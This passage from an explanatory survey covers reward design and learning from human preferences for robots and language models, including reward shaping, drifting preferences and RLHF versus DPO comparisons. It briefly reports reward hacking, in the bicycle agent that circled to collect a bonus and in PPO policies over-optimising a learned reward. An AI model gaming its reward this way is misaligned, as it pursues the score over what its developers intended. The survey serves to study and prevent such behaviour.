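Ma and colleagues showed 20 students the final robot trained with comments and the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran slightly more slowly. The automatic search had optimised only for speed, so the comments had improved something other than speed. This was a single task with one sequence of comments, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

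*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop. After each training run, a user watches a video and describes what went wrong, without seeing the code. In one case, the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, but it didn't specify which way up. After the user clarified this, the language model rewrote the reward and a new policy learned the intended position.

The researchers also tested two rounds of feedback on a task where a robot arm stacks one cube on another. When GPT-4 had seen an expert-written reward for a different task, feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Without that example, the first programs were worse and feedback helped less. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so other users might get worse results.

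More recent work has mostly tried to reduce human effort or training. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) compares a newer method for writing rewards with Eureka and Text2Reward, using the benchmarks' own measures of success instead of human judgement. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that revises the robot's behaviour after each trial. This is much faster but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

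| Method | Rounds | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, automatic | 5 rounds of 16 programs, with 5 restarts | Up to 400 per task |
| Eureka with human comments | 5 programs and 4 comments | 5 |
| Text2Reward, cube stacking | First program and 2 revisions | 3 for each starting program |
| *Act-Observe-Rewrite* | One trial per revision | None |

Eureka and Text2Reward keep the reward fixed within each training run and train a new policy for each new reward program. This avoids having to rescore stored experience whenever the reward changes, but it is slow. Each policy for Text2Reward's cube-stacking benchmark takes between half an hour and ten hours to train.

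### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

The closest equivalent to DPO for robots is contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly on people's choices, in this case between short clips of behaviour.

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Contrastive preference learning differs mainly in assuming that they prefer the clip with better decisions, which it measures by adding up the advantages in each clip. Suppose one robot starts far from a cup and moves steadily towards it, while another starts beside the cup and wanders away. The second may collect more reward for being near the cup, but the first makes better decisions.

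COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but it measures each action against the agent's current behaviour. Contrastive preference learning measures it against the best possible behaviour. If the training objective includes a bonus for keeping actions varied, with strength α, the advantage of an action under the best policy is exactly α log π*(action). The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the unknown advantages:

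P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × [sum of log π for A's actions − sum of log π for B's actions])

This version leaves out the discount that gives later actions less weight. The predicted chance that people prefer A is 74% if each clip has three actions, α is 0.5, and the policy gives each action a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B.

This approach makes most sense when developers already have many comparisons and further practice would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Training can then use stored clips without a simulator or new trials on the robot. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gets its comparisons from a model that can interpret images and text, instead of from people.

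A reward model is more useful when the agent has to find behaviour that the stored clips don't contain. Pref-GUIDE's agents kept exploring for up to 50 minutes after people left, and the reward model could score whatever they tried. Contrastive preference learning can't score new behaviour unless someone compares new clips. Comparing clips from the current policy would make it a live method, but the robot would have to keep practising while someone judged the results.

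## What happens to learning when the reward changes during training?

Most live methods, unlike Eureka and Text2Reward, change the reward after the policy has learned from the old version. This can alter the goal of training, and it can also leave the policy learning from outdated scores.

### When a bonus changes the goal

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and gave it extra reward for progress towards a goal. Bahrpeyma recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles and collect this reward instead of reaching the goal. Suppose a rider earns 1 point for every metre gained and loses nothing for riding away. A lap that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points, and the rider can repeat it forever.

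Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent waits for it. Suppose γ is 0.9, place A has a potential of 0, and place B, nearer the goal, has a potential of 10. Going from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Going back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the loop's total reward is 0.

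The same cancellation happens on any route. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves, and likewise for every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from s₀, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

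In a task that ends, the bonus from the final state's potential doesn't shrink to zero. Because this bonus depends on where the agent finishes, it can change the best policy. Designers therefore set the potential of every final state to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus based on moves between situations is safe in every environment. A safe bonus doesn't necessarily help, though. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps its value estimates in a table, potential-based shaping works like starting the table at Φ instead of zero, so the agent gets a head start from a good potential but has to unlearn a bad one. In the idealised theory, adding a constant to the potential should make no difference, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, worked.

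### Potentials that change during training

If human feedback is to guide the potential, the potential has to change as the feedback arrives. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives such changes if the bonus uses the right version at each end of a move:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Φₖ is the version of the potential in use at step k. When the agent leaves a state, it must give up the same potential it gained on arriving. Suppose a trainer lowers the potential of B from 10 to 4 just after the agent arrives there. If the agent gives up only 4 on leaving, it loses 3.6 after discounting and earns 5.4 from the loop. If it gives up the original 10 and the new value applies from its next visit, it earns nothing from the loop.

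The new potentials can come from any source, including people. The proof is harder to apply when the potentials depend on the agent's own value estimates. Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee then covers only a larger problem whose state includes the state of the learner, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. Errors about whether the guarantee holds can go unnoticed. Other researchers built on dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method, before Behboudian and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that it could change the best policy after all.

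### What the guarantee means for a chatbot

When a language model writes a response, the first situation is the prompt, each token creates a new situation, and the last is the finished response. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the bonuses for the whole response add up to −Φ(prompt). If a reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1, and the prompt has a potential of 0.5, the totals become 1.5 and 0.5. Every response to that prompt loses the same 0.5, so neither the ranking nor the best KL-penalised policy changes. The bonuses might make it easier to learn which tokens were promising, but they can't provide any information about which response is better.

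A guarantee that changing the reward preserves rankings cannot apply to a refitted reward model, because developers refit the model to change some of those rankings. Whether the new rankings are better depends on whether people agree with them.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claims that a learned bonus can be added to the reward without changing the best policy. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. The policy then trains on the reward model's score plus 0.3 times the network's output. Chu argues that this output is a sum of potential differences between successive tokens, so it depends only on the first and last states.

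The last state, however, is the response itself. With γ = 1, the sum is Φ(prompt and response) − Φ(prompt), and Chu doesn't set the first term to zero. Suppose responses A and B score 2.0 and 1.9 and have final potentials of 0 and 1. Without the prompt's potential, which is the same for both, their totals are 2.0 and 2.2, so the bonus reverses the ranking. A γ below 1 doesn't solve the problem. Chu's formula sums the bonuses without discounting later ones, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel either.

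MeRLa also penalises the network for departing from the potential-based form, and Chu reports a final penalty of only 0.0034. A small penalty doesn't show that the ranking is safe, because any way of scoring finished responses can be written in this form by giving the prompt a potential of zero and each finished response a potential equal to its score.

The results suggest that the bonus changes the relative scores. Chu's main experiment uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to every response would have no effect. Yet MeRLa raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 from 84.3% to 90.8%, averaged over three runs. The bonus may have corrected the reward model, but it could also introduce errors. Chu's further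 claim that MeRLa can't reduce expected performance, whatever the original reward, relies on the same faulty guarantee.

### A fixed change of scale

Developers can also alter a learned reward with a formula that stays the same throughout training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Preference As Reward (PAR). It subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the new one and applies the logistic function. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response. PAR rescales the learned reward instead of adding a term to a task reward, so it isn't shaping by Bahrpeyma's definition, despite the paper's title.

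If the reference response scores 0, increasing a new response's score from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to the reward, but increasing it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.0016. The policy therefore gets almost no extra reward for very high scores, which were the least reliable. When Fu and colleagues used ordinary PPO, quality began to fall once the average score reached about 6.

PAR ranks individual responses in the same order as the original score but can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy scores 0 half the time and 6 the other half, while another always scores 2. The first has the higher average score (3 versus 2) but the lower average reward under PAR (0.75 versus 0.88). PAR therefore changes the goal too, but only once, before training starts.

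The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and had another language model compare its responses with those of the supervised model. After one pass through the data, the length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% with PAR and 0.1% with ordinary PPO. But the best checkpoints from each run were almost equal, at 69.4% with PAR and 70.5% with ordinary PPO. PAR gave developers more time to stop training before quality collapsed, but its best model was no better.

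Training with GRPO did not collapse even without PAR. Fu and colleagues think this is probably because GRPO has no critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward.

### Old rewards in the agent's memory

A critic's predictions become outdated when the reward changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step forever and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the critic correctly predicts a discounted total of 10. A refit then halves the reward, and the correct total becomes 5. Critics commonly learn from the latest reward plus their own discounted prediction for the next step, so the first new target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Even if the critic matches every target exactly, it needs 22 rounds to remove 90% of the error. With γ at 0.99, it needs about 230. Until then, the policy learns from predictions partly based on the old reward.

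Many algorithms for robots also reuse old experience. They store each action and its reward in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so the robot needs less practice. After several reward updates, the buffer contains scores from several versions of the reward model. The same movement might appear with both an old score of 0.8 and a new score of 0.1. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need much more practice.

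Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, keep the old experience and correct its scores:

1. Before any feedback arrives, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips, and an ensemble of three reward models learns from the choices.
3. The updated ensemble rescores everything in the replay buffer.
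4. The agent trains on the rescored experience and gathers more until the next round of feedback.

The third step uses extra computation but no extra human judgements or practice. Lee and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, using 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Over ten runs, rescoring significantly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further. They report these results only as learning curves for one task, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

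With 1,400 comparisons, Lee and colleagues' complete method matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A modernised version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 human choices, far fewer than the 900 in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiment, although Lee and colleagues gave the feedback themselves.

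Rescoring corrects the stored rewards, but the critic's predictions stay out of date until it trains on the corrected rewards. Language models trained with PPO mostly learn from fresh responses, so they have few old rewards to correct, but their critics also need time to adjust to the new reward. GRPO and DPO avoid this particular delay because they have no critic.

### How fast can the reward change?

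If the reward changes too slowly, it becomes outdated, but if it changes too quickly, the learner may never have time to adapt. In the research that Bahrpeyma reviewed, no general result relates the speed of reward updates to the stability of learning or to the amount of experience needed, and developers choose update intervals by trial and error. The guarantee for changing potentials doesn't help, because it covers which policy is best but not whether a learner will find it.

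The replay buffer makes the choice harder, even for potential-based shaping. If the buffer keeps the potentials that applied when the agent acted, the bonuses still cancel along the original trajectory, but each training batch mixes bonuses from different versions of the potential. If the algorithm recalculates every bonus with the latest potential, the batch is consistent, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after each revision. Recalculating only the part of each bonus that depends on the state the agent reaches is worse, because the bonuses no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a period and then clearing or reweighting the buffer, which loses some experience, but found no controlled study of these trade-offs.

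Experiments with language models don't settle the question either. The online and periodic schedules in Asghari and colleagues differ both in how often the reward changes and in whether the models restart each time, and online training declined without the ε term. Chu fed the frozen MeRLa network internal representations from the policy instead of from a fixed model, so the bonus shifted as the policy changed. The win rate fell from 90.8% to 87.1%. R2M also uses the policy's changing representations, with a reported benefit, but it retrains its added module at every step. The difference may be because a changing input does harm mainly when the network receiving it can't adapt.

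Bahrpeyma recommends always including a run that uses the same reward but doesn't update it. Without one, a gain from a better reward can look like a gain from updating the reward during training.

### How long should old feedback count?

Pipelines often pool all the comparisons they have collected. If only the policy has changed, an old comparison is still correct, although it concerns responses that the policy may no longer write. If people have changed their minds, the label is wrong. Training on newer feedback doesn't necessarily undo the effect of the old labels. Zhang found that a scorer barely changed when feedback on mathematics was reversed.

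A simple remedy is to give each label less weight as it ages. If the weight falls by 5% a week, a label counts for 36% as much as a new one after 20 weeks and 7% as much after a year. But the model then learns from less data. If people provide the same number of labels every week, their total weight never exceeds that of 20 weeks of new labels.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), multiplies the loss for each preference pair by a weight that shrinks with age and leaves the rest of DPO unchanged. In one test, they spread 10,000 pairs over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs before a certain step, and another labelled the rest. A discount of 0.95 per step gives the later preferences much more influence:

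| Step at which preferences change | Share of labels with new preferences | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the change came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences because they were in the majority. NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting current preferences. The two methods performed about equally when the change reversed no more than 70% of the labels or when there was no change.

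Son and colleagues also simulated gradual drift by moving from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO was right on more than 60% of test pairs, and ordinary DPO on about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference. On a small synthetic problem, they tried a sliding window, which ignores labels older than a set age. With a well-chosen window length, it eventually matched NS-DPO, but it learned more slowly and was more sensitive to that choice.

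All of this drift was artificial, and the tests measured how well the implicit reward ranked given responses, not the quality of the responses the policy generated. Son and colleagues used fixed datasets and left the online version to future work.

Their theory, which covers a simplified class of policies, recommends a discount of 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is the total drift in preferences, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. The discount is hard to choose because developers need to know the drift in advance. If 0.95 is right for one amount of drift, 0.90 is right for four times as much. Learning is also slower than in standard results without drift. The bound on the error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

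Discounting also assumes that a changed answer reflects a changed preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and did so more often on difficult choices.

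Random variation alone could produce these figures. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a constant reward gap of 1.4 between two options picks the less favoured one 20% of the time. But Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random variation would have reduced agreement by the same amount at any interval, so some people's preferences, or at least their ways of deciding, probably changed.

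Even a lasting change isn't always an improvement in judgement. Some participants came to consider fewer features of the patients, which could reflect either a clearer view of what matters or fatigue. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Discounting answers by their age can't separate the two. If the change is only noise, discounting gives less weight to old answers that are as informative as new ones.

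## Which approach gets more from each human judgement?

When RLHF and DPO learn from the same human comparisons, whichever produces the better policy has got more out of each judgement. But an ordinary test of RLHF against DPO changes three things at once:

- RLHF fits a separate reward model, while DPO relies on the policy's implicit reward.
- RLHF trains the policy on new responses that it writes along the way, while DPO normally uses stored ones.
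- RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, while DPO uses a classification loss.

Online DPO helps separate these differences. When a reward model labels the pairs, online DPO uses a separate reward and new responses, as RLHF does, but keeps DPO's loss.

### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an open 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same preference pairs. They used 60,908 pairs from each of four datasets and 20,465 from Chatbot Arena. For PPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs. Each score below is an average across six kinds of ability, such as reasoning, coding and safety, measured on 11 benchmarks.

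| Preference pairs | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, but the two datasets of direct human comparisons provide little evidence that PPO is better. On HH-RLHF, its lead was only 0.1 points. On Chatbot Arena, its lead came entirely from the safety tests, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. Without those tests, DPO would have led by 0.9 points.

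The choice of comparisons mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the model with DPO on each of 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-labelled pairs, scored about the same as HH-RLHF, with 158,530 (58.0 against 58.1). HelpSteer may have needed fewer pairs because its annotators rated several aspects of each response separately instead of giving one overall verdict, though differences in the datasets' prompts and responses may also have contributed.

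Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported a clearer win for PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF with each method. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and called the rest ties. Iterative DPO, with a reward model as the labeller, narrowed the gap, with PPO preferred 36% of the time and iterative DPO 28%. As scored by a reward model not used in training, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

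Their safety experiments show that stored comparisons can be a poor match for the policy being trained. The starting model had been trained on general instructions, not on responses like those in the safety dataset. With PPO, 99.5% of its responses were safe, compared with 55.4% with DPO. Training the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

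Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps between PPO and DPO in competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of one set of problems before training with either method, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. But the reward came from running the programs on test cases, so the result is only weak evidence of how well either method uses human judgements.

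PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while iterative DPO reached 34.2%. Normalising the reward signal, using much larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised PPO's success rate to 44.4%. A team that tuned PPO less carefully could easily have concluded that DPO was better.

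### New responses, same labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed where the responses came from. They used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of widening it without limit. A simulated judge with 11 billion parameters relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For the online policy, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new responses during training, so both policies depended on the same judgements.

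Among policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, the online ones generally did better. The best online policy also beat the best offline one on all four datasets. The comparison gave the offline method an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online method.

A comparison seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write responses like the two in the pair. Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers more responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. Training on the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The shuffled pairs were little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, but a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

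Training on better responses didn't solve the problem either. The judge labelled pairs written by the finished online policy, which was far better than the starting model, but a new offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. This suggests that developers who pay people to compare responses may get more from comparisons of their own model's responses, even when another model's are much better.

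Tang and colleagues also found that a policy's accuracy at ranking responses poorly predicted the quality of the responses it wrote. The offline policies' implicit rewards ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies ranked less than half of them correctly but wrote better responses.

The online policies in this experiment had both a separate preference model and new responses, so either could have caused the gain. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by using the same labeller for every version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The labeller was a public reward model for chat and an answer checker for mathematics. The versions trained with DPO differed only in how recent their responses were. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the others,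 the researchers replaced the model that wrote them with the latest policy after a set number of updates. They also trained a version with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Writer of the responses | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Partly online DPO | Replaced every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
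| Partly online DPO | Replaced every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Partly online DPO | Replaced every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Current policy | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Current policy | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage over DPO once DPO had newer responses and the same labeller. In mathematics, the differences between the versions with newer responses were about the size of the random error. On the two chat tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, online DPO scored higher on one and GRPO on the other when GPT-4o was the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO scored higher on both.

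The responses can come from an older version of the policy, but how much older depends on the task. Replacing the model that generates the responses every 100 updates worked in mathematics but made chat training unstable. The chat experiment had only 1,000 prompts, and the policy went through all of them in 32 updates.

These results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' programming tests, in which iterative DPO failed. One difference is that the policy in those tests often produced no correct program to use as the preferred response. On one benchmark, Xu and colleagues then used a stored solution, so many pairs contained a response that the policy would not have written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts for which the policy produced no correct response.

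Developers can also use a separate reward model with stored responses and no reinforcement learning. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) turned a reward model's scores for two stored responses into target probabilities and trained a small language model to match them. The trained model ranked 56.0% of new pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers call this result preliminary. The comparison is also uneven, because DPO had no access to the reward model.

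The main comparisons differ in what they change:

| Comparison | Separate or implicit reward | Responses | Way of training the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO in Ivison and colleagues | Differs | Differ | Differs |
| PPO and DPO on dialogue in Xu and colleagues | Differs | Differ | Differs |
| PPO and iterative DPO on dialogue in Xu and colleagues | Both separate | New continuously or in rounds | Differs |
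| Online and offline IPO in Tang and colleagues | Differs | Differ | Same |
| Original and shuffled pairs in Tang and colleagues | Same labels | Same, in a different order | Same |
| Online and offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues | Same labeller | Differ | Same |
| Online DPO and GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues | Same labeller | Both new | Differs |

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

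It is odd that a reward model helps, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy adds none by writing more responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations for why it helps to train a reward model first and then use reinforcement learning. The best-supported explanation was that judging a response is often simpler than generating one. A reward model can learn the simple judgement from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple judgement.

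A small example shows how a simple reward can lead to a complicated policy. Suppose a response consists of an opening and an ending. It earns 1 point if the ending names a source and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the opening. The reference model uses three openings equally often, but it names a source more often after some than after others. With β at 0.5, the best KL-penalised policy looks like this:

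| Opening | Reference model names a source | Best policy uses this opening | Best policy names a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Researchers found" | 90% | 54% | 99% |
| "I think" | 50% | 33% | 88% |
| "Everyone knows" | 10% | 13% | 45% |

In the formula for the best policy, exp(reward/β) is about 7.4 for a response that names a source and 1 for one that doesn't. The total weight after "Researchers found" is 0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 = 6.8. After "Everyone knows" it is 1.6, so "Everyone knows" becomes a rarer opening, even though the reward doesn't depend on the opening.

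The reward model has one rule to learn. The policy has to adjust the probability of every opening by an amount that depends on what the reference model tends to write next, so 1,000 openings would need 1,000 adjustments. DPO has to learn them all from human comparisons. Under RLHF the policy has to learn them too, but it can train on its own responses, which the reward model scores without further human judgement.

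Shi and colleagues show that the same thing happens at every token of a real response. Using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), they fitted a separate reward model and an implicit reward to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The separate model outperformed the implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

The argument has limits. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed that an implicit reward can identify correct answers that the model can't write, so difficulty in writing answers doesn't always make the implicit reward inaccurate. A real network also generalises across similar openings, so it wouldn't need separate comparisons for each one.

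Shi and colleagues' proof that RLHF needs fewer comparisons when only a few features matter is also weaker in practice than it looks. It covers two-token responses, and its lower limit on DPO's error applies only when the number of comparisons is at least roughly d², where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, that is about a million comparisons. To get the full advantage, reward learning also has to search for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

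Shi and colleagues give a practical alternative with an error of at most about √(k log(d)/n), where k is the number of features that matter, d is the total number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and a million comparisons, this limit is 0.008, ignoring constants. The limit for DPO is d/n, or 0.001. The practical method may do much better than its limit, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO.

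### When theory favours DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, found conditions in which DPO makes better use of the comparisons. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of d_P features. They also assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that training finds the exact minimum of each loss. With n comparisons, the error from limited data is then on the order of

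RLHF: √(d_R/n)  DPO: d_P/(βn)

If both have 100 features and β is 0.1, the errors are as follows, ignoring constants:

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many. DPO needs more comparisons to catch up when the policy needs more features than the reward. With 1,000 policy features and 100 reward features, it would catch up only at a million comparisons. Nika and colleagues note that large language models are usually trained on fewer comparisons than they have features, which favours RLHF.

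The KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching the highest possible reward, and more data doesn't remove that loss while β stays fixed. RLHF can reduce β towards zero in this setting, but doing so with DPO increases its error, which has β in the denominator. Even when β shrinks at the best rate for DPO, the method loses its faster improvement, because its error falls only as fast as √(d_P/n), the same rate as for RLHF.

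DPO has a more lasting advantage when the reward model can't represent what people want. Suppose people like answers of medium length, but the reward model can only make its score rise or fall steadily with length. RLHF then keeps a constant error, however many comparisons it collects. A policy with suitable features can still learn to write medium-length answers. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can shrink the error by lowering β as the amount of data grows.

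If neither the reward model nor the policy is flexible enough, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. Shi and colleagues prove that they do equally well when the two networks can express exactly the same rewards. Online DPO can beat both in that case, because its comparisons concentrate on responses that the current policy generates. When one network can express more than the other, either RLHF or DPO can do better.

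Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large by freezing parts of the networks. RLHF beat online DPO when they restricted only the policy, and lost when they restricted only the reward model. It also lost when they restricted both, probably because the restricted reward model was so weak. A developer's choice between the methods therefore depends on which network is more limited.

### Responses that no comparison covers

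All these error formulas depend on how well the comparisons cover the responses that the policy might write. Song and colleagues show that if the reward's average squared error is ε on the reference model's responses, the finished policy falls short of the best one by at most about C√ε, where C is the largest factor by which a policy can raise the reference model's probability of any response. C can be smaller for RLHF, which needs coverage only within a KL distance of 2R/β from the reference model, where R is the largest absolute score that the reward model can give.

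That distance can be large. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the distance is 20, and a policy within that limit can make a rare response about 485 million times more likely. So the guarantee may be too loose to be of much use.

Xu and colleagues showed the problem on a toy task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, although the comparisons didn't cover it. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low because the KL penalty applied to whatever the policy generated.

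This penalty appears to account for part of RLHF's advantage, since Song and colleagues improved DPO by adding it. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, their hybrid method raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% with ordinary DPO to 50.5%, and that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both hybrid results were still below published results for PPO.

Coverage doesn't fully explain the advantage of online training, though. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset contained every response from the online run, but training on it was still a poor substitute for training online.

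### How many of the judgements came from people?

Few of these experiments show how many human comparisons each method needs. Xu and colleagues had about 170,000 comparisons for dialogue and more than 30,000 for safety, but they tested PPO and DPO at only one size of each dataset, as did Ivison and colleagues. Such tests show which method produced the better policy, but not how many more comparisons the other method would have needed to match it.

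Shi and colleagues varied the number of judgements, but they measured how well the rewards ranked responses, not the quality of a policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues reported a tenfold reduction in the judgements needed, but they used simulated choices, and their offline baseline was RLHF with a fixed reward model, not DPO.

Simulated judges supplied all the preferences in Tang and colleagues' experiment, and Lanchantin and colleagues collected no new human judgements. Even when people had chosen between the stored responses, other models or automatic benchmarks graded the finished policies. The source of the judgements can change the result. Zhang reported that ARF-RLHF had an advantage over DPO, but it disappeared when human-labelled comparisons replaced labels from the method's own scorer.

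None of these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026, gave RLHF and online DPO equal numbers of new human judgements as their policies changed. The closest test with human labels is Ivison and colleagues' run on HH-RLHF, where PPO scored 0.1 points higher than DPO. Crowdworkers had chosen between other models' responses before the run, so neither method received live feedback.

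## What does each approach cost to build and run?

Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, is the simplest approach to build. Developers collect the labels, then train one model. The other approaches need more models, more generated responses or people available during training.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | RLHF with a frozen reward model | Live reward updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Policy, sometimes the reference model | Policy, reference model and usually a judge | Policy, reference model, reward model and, with PPO, a critic | Similar to RLHF, but the reward model is also in training |
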